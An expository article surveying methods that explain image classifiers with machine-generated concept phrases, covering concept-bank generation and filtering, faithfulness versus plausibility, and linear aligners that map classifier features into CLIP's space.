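# Explaining image classifiers in words with machine-generated concept lists, and testing the explanations

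## What a verbal explanation of an image classifier claims

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Much of the research uses the list from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 categories, such as goldfish and volcano. Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled pictures. Neither the training data nor the network's output includes reasons for the labels.

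A verbal explanation is a short phrase or sentence, added after an image is classified, that is meant to give the reason for the label, such as "orange mottled plumage" for a brambling. In recent work, a large language model (LLM), which handles only text, or a vision-language model (VLM), which handles images and text, writes a list of candidate phrases, and a separate procedure picks the ones that fit what the classifier computes. It is harder to say what would make a phrase true than to find one that sounds right, and the answer depends on what happens inside the classifier.

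### From picture to label

Most classifiers work in two steps. An encoder f turns the image x into a list of numbers, z = f(x), called the feature vector. It typically has several hundred to a few thousand entries. A last layer then scores every class. It holds one list of weights per class, w_c, which stays the same for every image, and computes

logit_c = w_c · z

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Most networks also add a constant for each class. The result is the logit, the raw score for class c. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities.

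As an invented example, suppose an image has the feature vector z = [2, 1, 3], and the weights are [2, 1, 0] for "brambling" and [1, 1, 0] for "house finch". The logits are 5 and 3, so the classifier predicts "brambling", with a probability of about 88% if these are the only two classes. Suppose also that the first entry of z grows with the amount of orange in the plumage and the third with the number of seeds on the ground. Setting the first entry to zero gives logits of 1 and 1, a tie. Setting the third to zero changes neither logit, because both classes give it zero weight. Information about the seeds can therefore be read from the feature vector even though it has no effect on the label.

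In real networks, an attribute usually corresponds to a direction that mixes many entries, and no entry comes with a name. The weights do have some recognisable structure. Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, plotted the class weights of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, and found sharks and rays in one cluster and small birds such as the robin and the jay in another. But an ordinary classifier cannot take a phrase like "orange mottled plumage" as input, so the words for an explanation have to come from outside the classifier.

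The usual source is CLIP, a VLM that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its image encoder and text encoder output vectors of the same length. Radford and colleagues trained the two together on 400 million images with their accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 pairs, pushing the vectors of each true pair together and the vectors of the wrong pairings, about a billion per batch, apart. As a result, a text's vector lies close to the vectors of the images it fits. To classify an image, one encodes the name of each class as text and picks the class whose vector is nearest to the image's. On ImageNet, this method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

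"Close" here means high cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose an image has the vector [1, 1, 0]. A text at [2, 2, 0] scores 4 / (√2 × 2√2) = 1, a perfect match. A text at [0, 1, 1] scores 1/2, and one at [0, 0, 5] scores 0. Sammani and Deligiannis use the pair [1, 1, 0] and [2, 2, 0] to warn that cosine similarity depends only on direction, since the pair scores 1 even though one vector is twice as long as the other. Length does affect logits, because doubling z doubles every w_c · z.

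CLIP's similarity scores measure how well a text matches an image, so on their own they don't describe any other classifier. Explaining another network requires a further step that connects the text to that network's z.

### Three claims in one phrase

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a photograph that a classifier labels "brambling" (a finch with an orange breast). The lower part of the picture shows seeds. Two earlier explanation methods produce phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", while the paper's method, FaithTrace, produces "orange mottled plumage".

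Any of these phrases, offered as an explanation, could mean three different things:

- Presence: the attribute is in the image. A person can check this by looking.
- Representation: the network encodes the attribute, so that one could recover it from z or from some earlier layer.
- Dependence: the prediction relied on the attribute. Had the network encoded it differently, the score for "brambling" would have changed.

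"Birdseed" is present in the image, but Yamauchi and colleagues reject it as too generic because many birds eat seeds off the ground, so it does not explain why the label is "brambling" and not some other bird. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a classifier can rely on a cue that many classes share, or on one that has nothing to do with the animal. Yamauchi and colleagues themselves credit a "glass aquarium" in the background with driving a "goldfish" prediction. Whether the seeds mattered depends on this particular network, so general facts about birds can't settle it.

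Dependence on a concept can also mean either that the concept affects a class's score or that it affects the choice between classes, and the two are easy to confuse. In the toy case, suppose the seeds had a weight of 1 for both classes. The logits would then be 8 and 6, and removing the seeds would lower both the brambling and house finch logits by 3, leaving the probabilities, and so the choice between the two birds, unchanged.

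The gap between representation and dependence also occurs in trained networks. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches and processes a vector for each, to count black shapes on a grid. They measured representation with linear probes, small classifiers trained to predict the count from a vector inside the network. They measured dependence with activation patching, which copies a vector from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checks whether the predicted count changes. In the final layers, probes read the count from the vectors of object patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those vectors did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but swapping a single object's vector could change the predicted count from 1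 to 2 or from 2 to 1.

The experiment used only one synthetic task, one trained network and 20 image pairs. Part of the late-layer result is unsurprising, because this kind of network computes its output from a separate summary vector, which the patches have few layers left to influence. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a network can contain information without using it.

A phrase can also explain a label well even though it describes the picture falsely. Sammani and Deligiannis ranked phrases by their similarity to the features of a large transformer that had labelled a picture "tench", a freshwater fish. The top phrase was "10 legs". They suspect that the fins, split over several patches, resemble legs to the network. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) examines a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that ResNet-50 labels "shovel". The method traces the error to two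 concepts, "dirt" and "ski pants", which people often wear when they clear snow from a driveway. If this account is right, "ski pants" is a good explanation of the label despite being a false description of the picture. A method that outputs only true descriptions will therefore miss some of the errors that people most want explained.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms come from research on language systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For a short phrase about an image, faithfulness is mostly about the dependence claim, or how much the output depended on what the phrase describes. Presence makes the phrase more plausible, because people can see the seeds and the orange breast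 for themselves. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that an explanation can be objectively correct about the picture and still be unfaithful if the model reached the same answer in another way.

*Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) makes a similar distinction between "introspection" ("this is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation") and "justification" ("because it has red eyes"). A good justification must be true of the image and distinguish the class from others. "Orange mottled plumage" meets both conditions, while "feeding on ground" meets only the first. But someone can write a sentence that meets both without examining the network's internals.

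Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, because someone who already knew how the model reasons would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve users' performance without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model, even though every explanation would be false.

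They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input where the two differ. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. Nobody can measure this directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says that researchers use proxies, each with its own assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models. It calls faithfulness "an open validation problem".

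### Why words at all

Before verbal explanations, the dominant kind of explanation was the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours each pixel by its importance to the prediction. An advantage of heatmaps is that a program computes them from the classifier itself. But researchers have repeatedly questioned whether heatmaps can be trusted, as *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) recounts. A more basic complaint, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) puts as "where" against "what", is that a heatmap marks a region but leaves the viewer to guess which feature of the region mattered.

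*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares a face classifier that detects pointy noses with one that detects big noses. Three different heatmap methods highlight the nose for both, although the two classifiers' outputs tend to move in opposite directions. Other attributes have no location to highlight. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, makes this point about general image properties such as colour, and warns that a heatmap may lead people to give such properties too little weight.

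Sammani and Deligiannis describe a classifier that labels a leatherback turtle "volcano". Heatmaps mark the main object, which does very little to explain the error. The sentence their method generates mentions a "bright red glow", which suggests that a shift in colour caused the error. One could test this specific hypothesis by recolouring the photograph. The extra detail also creates more ways for the explanation to be wrong, because its vocabulary comes from outside the classifier.

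### Learning explanations from written examples

One way to get sentences is to train a model to write them. The best-known design is NLX-GPT (Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis, 2022). Earlier systems used one model to answer and a second to explain. NLX-GPT joins CLIP's image encoder to a small language model, which writes the answer and the explanation as one string in the form "the answer is … because …". It is trained on datasets that pair each answer with a written rationale, to raise the probability of each word of the rationale given the words before it. Sammani and colleagues call the result faithful because a single model produces both parts.

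NLX-GPT is trained to reproduce the explanations that annotators wrote, and nothing in that training checks whether its answer depended on what those explanations describe. Jacovi and Goldberg had already said that plausibility dominates in such generators and that faithfulness isn't guaranteed. Sammani and Deligiannis, two of the three people who wrote the NLX-GPT paper, later reached much the same view. Their 2025 paper calls explanations of this type unfaithful because they reflect what annotators want. Yamauchi and colleagues repeat the criticism and cite that paper, so this is one argument rather than several independent findings.

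NLX-GPT can explain another classifier only by taking that classifier's answer and writing a rationale for it from CLIP's features of the image. It does not use the classifier's own features.

The phrase "human-written rationales" is misleading for ImageNet. For *Uni-NLX*, a version of NLX-GPT that covers seven tasks, Sammani and Deligiannis (2023) got explanations for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from ChatGPT. They gave it each class name without an image and asked for physical features, then attached each of the 50 descriptions per class to three training photographs. These rationales therefore don't even guarantee that the features they describe are present in the image. The trained model's explanation for a bald eagle includes a white head and a hooked yellow beak, but also a weight of up to 14 pounds and keen eyesight, which no photograph shows. Sammani and Deligiannis acknowledge in a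 footnote that by "explanations" they mean supplementary information, not an account of the model's decision process, but in their results section they still refer to concepts "which influenced the prediction".

The best direct evidence comes from *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024), which tested NLX-GPT, Uni-NLX and an older system by having them answer questions about greyscale images and explain their answers. The explanations still cited colours. Asked for the season in one grey picture, NLX-GPT answered "fall" because "the trees are green and the grass is dry". The green could not have come from the pixels, and Sieker and colleagues think the models infer it from context, since trees are usually green.

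They then showed the outputs to 160 people, who saw the pictures in colour and did not know about the manipulation. Half saw only the answers and half also saw the explanations. In the greyscale runs, where the answers were always wrong, people who saw explanations rated the systems as more competent, even at recognising colours. On a five-point scale, NLX-GPT's average colour rating on real photographs was 1.73 without explanations and 2.36 with them. Both numbers are low, and the size of the effect may not carry over to classifiers because these were question-answering systems on hand-picked failures, but the direction is still worrying. An automatic measure of similarity to the reference explanations did not detect the problem either, scoring NLX-GPT at 0.72 on photographs both with and without colour.

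### The parts of a zero-shot explanation

The alternative, called zero-shot explanation, uses no example rationales and leaves the classifier unchanged. It starts with a concept bank, a finite list of candidate phrases. FaithTrace, for example, uses an LLM and a VLM to write 130 phrases for each prediction. The method also needs a link between text and the classifier's features, often a small learned map into CLIP's space called an aligner, and a rule for selecting phrases. Researchers must then test whether the selected phrases are faithful.

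Each part can fail separately. If "orange mottled plumage" is missing from the bank, no rule can select it. If the link is poor, the phrase may correspond to the wrong direction in z. A selection rule that compares phrases with the whole image tends to pick whatever is conspicuous. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives an example in which such a rule returns "cushions" for a "cat" prediction, while the paper's own method returns "whisker spots". If the test only measures how well a phrase suits the picture, "birdseed" will pass whether or not the seeds affected the label.

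## Producing the candidate descriptions

To build a concept bank, researchers usually start by asking a language model what a class looks like. The model is either an LLM, which gets only the class name, or a VLM, which also gets the image. They then filter the answers, but the filters also make mistakes.

### Asking a language model about the class

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote prompts that several later papers reuse. They needed concepts for a concept bottleneck model (CBM), a classifier that first scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone, and wanted to avoid relying on human experts. They asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things people most often see around it, and its superclasses (the broader categories it belongs to). Each prompt opens with two worked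 examples that show the form of the answer and stay the same for every data set. Given examples for a goldfish and a beer glass, GPT-3 listed "a wet suit", "flippers", "a diving tank" and "a person wearing a scuba mask and breathing apparatus" for a scuba diver. Because the output varies between runs, Oikarinen and colleagues ran each prompt twice and merged the results.

The choice of questions affects what a bank can contain. The first question mostly produces parts, colours and shapes, while the second produces settings. For CUB, a data set of bird photographs sorted by species, Oikarinen and colleagues used only the first question and got 211 concepts. Because that question isn't about where a bird lives, a bank built this way is unlikely to contain a phrase like "wetland habitat", even if the classifier relies on the background.

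De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, call LLM-written concepts a standard solution where human supervision is unavailable, and they follow the same steps. Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, ask GPT-4 the first two questions. They build one concept bank for specific classes such as "Tibetan mastiff" and another for parent classes such as "dog". They leave out the level above, "animal", because its typical features, such as being alive and breathing, are hard to see in a picture.

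Other methods control the form of the answer more tightly. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) presents LAD, a method for naming what an unmodified classifier computes. LAD prompts gpt-4o-mini for exactly 25 phrases per class, each of two or three lowercase words, so "pointy ears" is allowed but "whiskers" is not. The prompt forbids the class name, its synonyms and empty words such as "object" and "photo". If some phrases fail the later checks, LAD prompts the model again and bans earlier phrases so that it has to produce new ones.

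TEXTER, Yamauchi and colleagues' method that returned "whisker spots" for a cat, and its successor FaithTrace both use GPT-3.5-turbo to write 100 phrases for the predicted class. The model writes about ten phrases per request, and every request includes the phrases so far. Each phrase has one to three words and must not contain the class name. Both methods request features of the object and of its surroundings. The prompt's worked example, a lemur, includes "gray fur" and "long tail" as well as "trees" and "branches".

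### Showing a vision-language model the picture

The other 30 phrases come from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. Yamauchi and colleagues give it the photograph and the class name, and ask it to look carefully and list features that are visible in the image and help identify the class. The prompt includes a worked example for a koi fish, with answers such as "curved tail fin" and "water surface". After removing duplicates, they have a bank of 130 phrases for one class in one picture.

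The two sources complement each other. GPT-3.5-turbo isn't given the photograph, so its 100 phrases describe the class in general. Qwen can pick up details that a general description would leave out, such as the hand holding a snake. But it has to be run again for every image, and its prompt is leading because it names the class the classifier predicted, which may be wrong. In one case that Yamauchi and colleagues examine, the classifier labels a jay "little blue heron", so the prompt asks which features of the jay help to identify it as a heron. This can draw out whatever in the picture could pass for a heron, but it may also lead the VLM to list heron features that the jay doesn't have. Neither paper reports how many of the winning phrases came from each source, so it is hard to tell how much the VLM adds.

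Neither generator has access to the classifier's weights or its training images. All 130 phrases are guesses about what a classifier could use.

Banks also differ in whether the classes share them. For ImageNet, Oikarinen and colleagues pooled the answers for all 1,000 classes into a bank of about 4,500 concepts, so phrases written for one class can help explain another. In one version of their model, the largest contributions for a photograph of a poodle, some of them negative, included "a ram" and "a marshmallow". TEXTER, FaithTrace and LAD use a separate list for each class. This keeps odd phrases out, but it means explanations can't include a resemblance to something unrelated, and such resemblances sometimes cause errors. The phrase "10 legs", which an earlier method ranked first for a tench, would probably not appear in a list about fish.

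### What the filters remove

Raw answers contain duplicates, class names and phrases too long to be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues apply five filters in turn.

The first filter deletes any phrase longer than 30 characters, to keep concepts simple. It removes clumsy phrases such as "white spots on the fur (in some cases)". It would also delete the phrase about the scuba mask, the only one in that answer that mentions the mask.

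The second filter deletes phrases that are too similar to a class name, since "this is a cat because it is a cat" explains nothing. Two text encoders, one of them CLIP's, turn each phrase and class name into vectors, and the filter deletes a phrase if its combined cosine similarity to any class name exceeds 0.85. This catches synonyms that a ban on the class name would miss, but it can also delete too much. In one run it deleted "truck driver" for being too similar to "truck". LAD compares words instead, with an exception for words that describe colour, texture, shape and similar properties. Without the exception, a ban on every word in "little blue heron" would delete "dark blue plumage".

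The next step is to remove near-duplicates. Oikarinen and colleagues delete a phrase if its similarity to one already in the bank exceeds 0.9. LAD's limit is 0.80, but the two limits aren't comparable, because LAD uses only CLIP's text encoder and puts "a photo of" before each phrase. Removing "4 wheels" when the bank has "four wheels" loses no information, but the same filter also deleted "a large boxy body" and "a large, muscular body" as too similar to "a large body". The first describes a truck and the second a horse, while "a large body" fits both.

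The fourth filter is meant to remove phrases for attributes that are absent from the training images. It averages the five highest scores CLIP gives to any training images for a phrase, and deletes the phrase if the average is below a cut-off. The cut-off is 0.28 for ImageNet and 0.25 for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes. Oikarinen and colleagues used different cut-offs because CLIP gives lower scores to low-resolution pictures. In CIFAR-10 the filter deleted "legs" and "long legs", although the classes include horse and deer, so a low CLIP score doesn't necessarily mean that an attribute is absent.

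The fifth filter runs after training. A CBM has one unit for each concept, and Oikarinen and colleagues drop a concept if the similarity between its unit's outputs and CLIP's scores on held-out images is below 0.45.

The table below illustrates the process for the class "automobile". The phrases and what happened to each come from the CIFAR-10 run. That run pooled the answers for all ten classes, so presenting these phrases as the answer for one class is a simplification.

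| Raw phrase | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| car | deleted | too close to "automobile" |
| vehicle | deleted | too close to "automobile" |
| 4 wheels | deleted | duplicate of "four wheels" |
| a gasoline station | deleted | duplicate of "a gas station" |
| windows all around | deleted | weak response from CLIP |
| passengers | deleted | weak response from CLIP |
| a wheel | deleted | the trained unit did not match the phrase |
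| four wheels | kept | |
| a steering wheel | kept | |
| a gas station | kept | |
| a road | kept | |

The filters cut the bank from 177 phrases to 174, 164, 154, 147 and finally 142. Without any filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car", so the filters clearly make the explanations more readable, but this doesn't show whether they make them more faithful. Oikarinen and colleagues set most thresholds by trial and error, choosing values that gave the most useful and explainable models.

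TEXTER and FaithTrace use a much simpler procedure. It relies on the prompt to keep phrases short, visual and free of class names, and Yamauchi and colleagues describe only one clean-up step in detail, removing duplicates.

### Faults that survive

Some phrases describe things that no photograph can show, even though the prompts ask for visual features. Yamauchi and colleagues collected explanations from older methods, and one for a bee eater, a brightly coloured bird, was "distinctive chirping sound". For an American bullfrog, a method that ranks phrases by CLIP similarity to the whole image chose "distinctive ribbit sound". In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) make the same complaint about LLM-written banks in general, giving the taste of food as an example.

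A CLIP-based filter may not catch these phrases, since a CLIP-based ranking put the one about ribbiting first for the bullfrog. Text about ribbiting probably often accompanies pictures of frogs in CLIP's training data, so the phrase can score well on a frog photograph even though the sound isn't visible.

Other phrases are visual and true of the class but false of the particular picture. TEXTER's explanation for the same bullfrog was "croaking near water", but the photograph doesn't clearly show water. A filter that works on the whole data set can't catch this, because plenty of other frog pictures do show water. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, check each training image separately. They give an object detector the phrases for the image's class and count a concept as present only if the detector finds it with enough confidence. This probably works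 better for parts such as beaks and wheels than for textures or behaviour.

An LLM agent can also repair the bank as the model trains. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one that removes concepts contributing little to any label. On CIFAR-10, some phrases that came from the class names matched nothing in the images, or at least nothing CLIP could detect. After four rounds, nine concepts remained. The pruning sometimes left a class with no concepts, so the agent had to add new ones.

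Another problem is that some phrases are generic. Older methods used "foraging behavior", which fits almost any bird, to explain the classifications of both a magpie and the jay mistaken for a heron. This is partly because GPT-3.5-turbo was prompted for general concepts that apply to many photographs. As with the birdseed, being generic doesn't by itself make the phrase wrong as an explanation.

At the other extreme, some phrases nearly restate the label. For a trilobite, one method returned "distinctive trilobed shape", which follows the rule against class names but repeats half of the name. FaithTrace itself returned "arthropod fossil", which is more a category than an attribute.

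Finally, a concept bank may lack the concepts needed to tell similar classes apart. Oikarinen and colleagues identified four types of error in their ImageNet model, including "no sufficient concept". Their example is a barn spider that the model labelled "European garden spider". They suggest that telling two species of snake apart may also depend on fine patterns that are hard to put into words. More prompting won't help if no short phrase describes the difference.

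*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) attributes missing and invented features in the descriptions to the LLM's limited knowledge. It therefore assembles a knowledge base of the features people commonly use to recognise each class, and has GPT-3.5-turbo describe the class using only that material. This may well give better descriptions of snakes and spiders, but a list that people would consider complete can still omit features that a particular classifier relies on.

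### What a finite list implies

The method selects a phrase by ranking those in the bank, so it always returns one. If the best phrase is missing from the bank, the method returns the next-best phrase, and the explanation doesn't show that a better one was missing.

Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest treating low similarity scores for every phrase and unstable rankings as warning signs. These signs can reveal a bank in which no phrase fits, but they are less useful when a wrong phrase fits fairly well. Suppose that most heron photographs in a training set carry the same photographer's stamp in one corner, and that the classifier has learned to rely on the stamp. An LLM given only the word "heron" will not list it. A VLM could detect it, but the VLM is prompted for features that help to identify a heron, so a sensible answer would leave the stamp out. Because the stamped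 pictures also show wetlands, the top phrase might then be "wetland habitat", a convincing but wrong explanation with a high score.

FaithTrace did return "wetland habitat" for the jay that the classifier labelled "little blue heron". Yamauchi and colleagues note that most of the training images for that class show wetlands, and they conclude that the background caused the error. This is a good result for the method but an easy case for the bank, because any bird guide mentions that herons live in wetlands and the prompt asks for surroundings. The "ski pants" behind the "shovel" error in the previous section would be harder. An LLM asked about shovels might mention snow, but probably not what people wear when they clear it. The generator finds shortcuts that match common knowledge about the class, but the most important shortcuts to find are often unexpected.

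Making the bank longer helps only up to a point. Yamauchi and colleagues describe the number of phrases as a trade-off between coverage and noise. As a rough illustration of the noise, suppose that the right phrase is in the bank and that each wrong phrase independently has a 1% chance of outscoring it by accident. With 25 phrases, the chance that at least one wrong phrase outscores the right one is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. With 130 phrases, it is 1 − 0.99¹²⁹, or about 73%. Real phrases overlap in meaning, so their scores aren't independent and the true figures will differ, but a longer bank still needs a more accurate selection rule.

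### Drawing the bank from data

One alternative starts from what a network encodes and looks for words afterwards. Gong and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the features of CLIP's image encoder. The autoencoder is a network that represents each feature vector with a few active units from a large dictionary. For every unit, they collect the training images that activate it most. A VLM describes those images, and an LLM condenses the descriptions into candidate phrases. An algorithm then picks phrases one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the reconstruction of the image vectors from the text vectors. It skips any phrase whose vector is a combination of those already chosen.

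With the same selection procedure, this bank gave higher average accuracy on three data sets than either LLM-written concepts or common words from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Accuracy also fell when Gong and colleagues took the concepts from a different encoder than the one they were explaining. This supports fitting the bank to the model, which can't be done from a class name alone.

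Before the final selection, an LLM scores each candidate from 1 to 10, with instructions to give high scores only to concepts that are visible, distinctive and free of shortcuts. In the example that Gong and colleagues show, "white bellies" gets 8 and "aquatic environment" gets 3. They then discard the low-scoring candidates. This filter makes sense for building a classifier on such concepts, but it is wrong for explaining an existing one. It would probably delete "wetland habitat", the phrase that explained why the jay was misclassified.

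Gong and colleagues also asked 39 volunteers to rate explanations on whether the concepts were visible, fitted the image and had a causal link to the label. The full method scored best, and the researchers credit the LLM's scoring step with removing non-causal concepts. However, these ratings measure how plausible the explanations seem to people, not how faithful they are to the classifier.

A simpler option is a general vocabulary compiled without particular classes in mind. In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), such a vocabulary gave accuracies 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher than LLM-generated concepts on four classifiers, for example 79.30% against 76.37% for one vision transformer. The paper attributes the difference to spurious and hallucinated associations in the LLM's lists. However, *Concepts in Motion* (2025), which studies video classifiers,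 says that concepts specific to a data set tend to raise accuracy. I don't expect accuracy to show which kind of list is better, because many quite different concept banks reach nearly the same accuracy.

### Measuring coverage

Accuracy reveals little about a bank, and the clearest evidence comes from Oikarinen and colleagues. When they generated the ImageNet bank a second time, they got 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523, and accuracy was 71.89%, against an average of 71.95%. Yet the concepts and weights behind individual decisions could differ considerably between the two models. Switching off all the filters on CIFAR-10 changed accuracy only from 86.26% to 86.56%, even though "cars" was then used to explain automobiles. *Concepts in Motion* sent one prompt to an LLM five times and got lists that varied in length and content, but accuracy changed only moderately. In some of these models,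 even random words can do about as well as real descriptions.

Accuracy does show when a set of descriptions fails completely. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried replacing GPT-3 with ConceptNet, a database of relations between everyday words. Accuracy on ImageNet was almost as good, at 71.52%, but on CUB it was only 2.19%, against 74.31% with GPT-3, because ConceptNet has no entries for names such as "Groove billed Ani". An LLM is therefore much better than such a database for rare classes, but smaller differences in accuracy between concept banks are hard to interpret.

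Akash and colleagues varied the number of phrases per class and measured how much the prediction degraded when they removed the top concepts from LAD's reconstruction of the features. The score rose from 0.860 with 10 phrases to 0.902 with 25 and 0.953 with 50, but only to 0.956 with 100. This suggests that 25 phrases are too few to capture everything the classifier uses. But each added phrase also gives LAD another direction for rebuilding the features, which could raise the score even if the phrase named the wrong thing.

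FaithTrace gives a more direct, though partial, measure of whether the phrase bank is adequate. It ranks phrases by their directional score, the rate at which the class's logit changes when the features move a tiny step toward the phrase. If even the top phrase has a negative score, no phrase in the bank raises the logit. Yamauchi and colleagues found this for 3.6% of 1,000 images with ResNet-50, and for 0.7% to 4.2% across their five classifiers. They attribute these cases to the finite bank. The true share of images with an inadequate bank is probably higher, since a bank can contain a phrase with a positive score and still lack the phrase that matters most.

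The same experiment suggests that most phrases in the bank are of little use. A phrase drawn at random had a negative score for 62% to 86% of the images, depending on the classifier, even though GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen had generated every phrase as a sign of the class. Some of these negative scores may come from errors in the link between text and features, which the score depends on.

It is unclear how much a stronger generator would help. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 where Oikarinen and colleagues had used GPT-3, but they also changed the classifier's design, so their results don't isolate the effect of the generator. All these methods use generators that are old by the standards of late 2026. A current model would presumably list fewer sounds and describe spiders more accurately, but it still couldn't infer from the word "heron" that the photographs carry a stamp.

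Measuring coverage properly requires data for which the right concepts are known in advance. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, argue that the usual data sets don't meet this condition, since it is unclear whether their concept lists are complete or which concepts are relevant. They instead use a set of 7,680 cartoon robots. Each robot has nine body parts that take one of two forms, and a known rule decides from the parts whether it is a "Glorp" or a "Drent". Foot shape, for example, can be pointed or flat, but it also has ten finer subtypes, and the rule can depend on either level. A researcher can therefore leave a relevant concept out of the bank, or describe it too coarsely, and observe the effect. However, the known rule determines only the labels, and a network trained on the robots may still learn a different way to predict them.

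## Linking a classifier's features to text

A text encoder can turn a phrase such as "orange mottled plumage" into a vector, but that vector can't be compared directly with the classifier's feature vector z because their entries stand for different things. The two vectors also usually differ in length. In ResNet-50, z has 2,048 entries, while text vectors have 512 in the version of CLIP that several of these methods use. Researchers therefore train a small map between the two vector spaces without changing the classifier. They differ on which way the map should run and what to train it on, and each choice introduces different errors.

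### Mapping features into CLIP's space

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, introduced the link that FaithTrace still uses. They ran the same photographs through a classifier's encoder and through CLIP's image encoder, which gave them a pair of vectors for each photograph. They then fitted an affine aligner, a map that only multiplies and adds:

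h(z) = Wz + b

Here W is a grid of numbers and b a list of numbers. Both are chosen to minimise the average, over the training images x, of

‖Wz + b − CLIP(x)‖²

which is the squared distance between the mapped features and CLIP's own vector for the image. This is ordinary linear regression, done once for each entry of CLIP's vector. It needs no captions or labels. Text comes in afterwards, through CLIP's text encoder.

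Moayeri and colleagues score a phrase by putting it into several templates, such as "a photo of the large …" and "art of the …", averaging the resulting text vectors, and taking the cosine similarity between the average and h(z). For a setting such as "in a tree", they also average over all the ImageNet class names so that the vector doesn't favour one object. Scoring a new phrase requires no further training. When they ranked ImageNet classes by similarity to "red food", American lobster was near the top, and the lowest-scoring lobster pictures showed uncooked lobsters.

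The aligner needs little data to fit. In a test with a different target network, about a fifth of ImageNet's training images worked as well as the full set, and Yamauchi and colleagues use 20% for FaithTrace. The aligner is deliberately simple because a more flexible map might change the meaning of the features it maps.

Moayeri and colleagues tested how well a linear map fits by measuring R², the share of the variation in the target vectors that the regression accounts for. It was above 0.6 across many pairs of networks, which is high for networks with different designs and training but still leaves up to 40% of the variation unexplained. They also classified images by comparing the aligned features with category names. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy on one set of 17 broad categories.

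Other tests went less well. Most of the aligned networks barely beat chance at recognising digits. On plain colour swatches, most did better than CLIP, but on RIVAL10, a set of photographs with 28 labelled attributes, scores were most reliable for parts and least reliable for colours. Matching a phrase such as "orange mottled plumage" to a photograph is harder than matching a colour to a swatch, because a photograph contains many colours and the phrase has to match the right one.

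### What the regression can get wrong

The aligner can produce wrong explanations because the regression fits it to reproduce CLIP's description of the image, whether or not the classifier's last layer uses the same information. In the toy classifier from the first section, the third entry of z grew with the number of seeds on the ground and had zero weight for both birds. CLIP's vectors presumably reflect visible seeds, so the regression would give that entry a large role in W. "Birdseed" would then score well as an explanation for a prediction that the seeds didn't affect.

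A subtler error is that the aligner can report things the classifier doesn't encode at all. As an invented example, suppose a classifier has one feature, which is 1 if the picture shows an orange bird and 0 otherwise. Among 20 training photographs, 8 of the 10 with an orange bird also show seeds, as do 2 of the 10 without one. If one entry of CLIP's vector is 1 for seeds and 0 for no seeds, the best linear prediction of that entry is

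seeds = 0.2 + 0.6 × orange

Given a picture of an orange bird on bare snow, the aligner outputs 0.8 for seeds, although the picture shows no seeds and the classifier has no feature for them.

A link can have a high R² on ImageNet and still replace the classifier's features with whatever usually accompanies them. R² is 0.36 in the example, but it would be 1 if all the orange birds and none of the others had appeared with seeds, and the classifier would still have no feature for seeds.

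*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* objects more broadly that a link through CLIP interprets the classifier by CLIP's notion of similarity and can import CLIP's biases, such as its tendency to be misled by words written in the picture. For an affine aligner, the concern about written words seems weak. If z contains no information about the writing, Wz + b can't recover it, and the poor results on digits fit this. The aligner can import CLIP's general associations, as with the seeds, but it can't add details of a particular image that the classifier has discarded.

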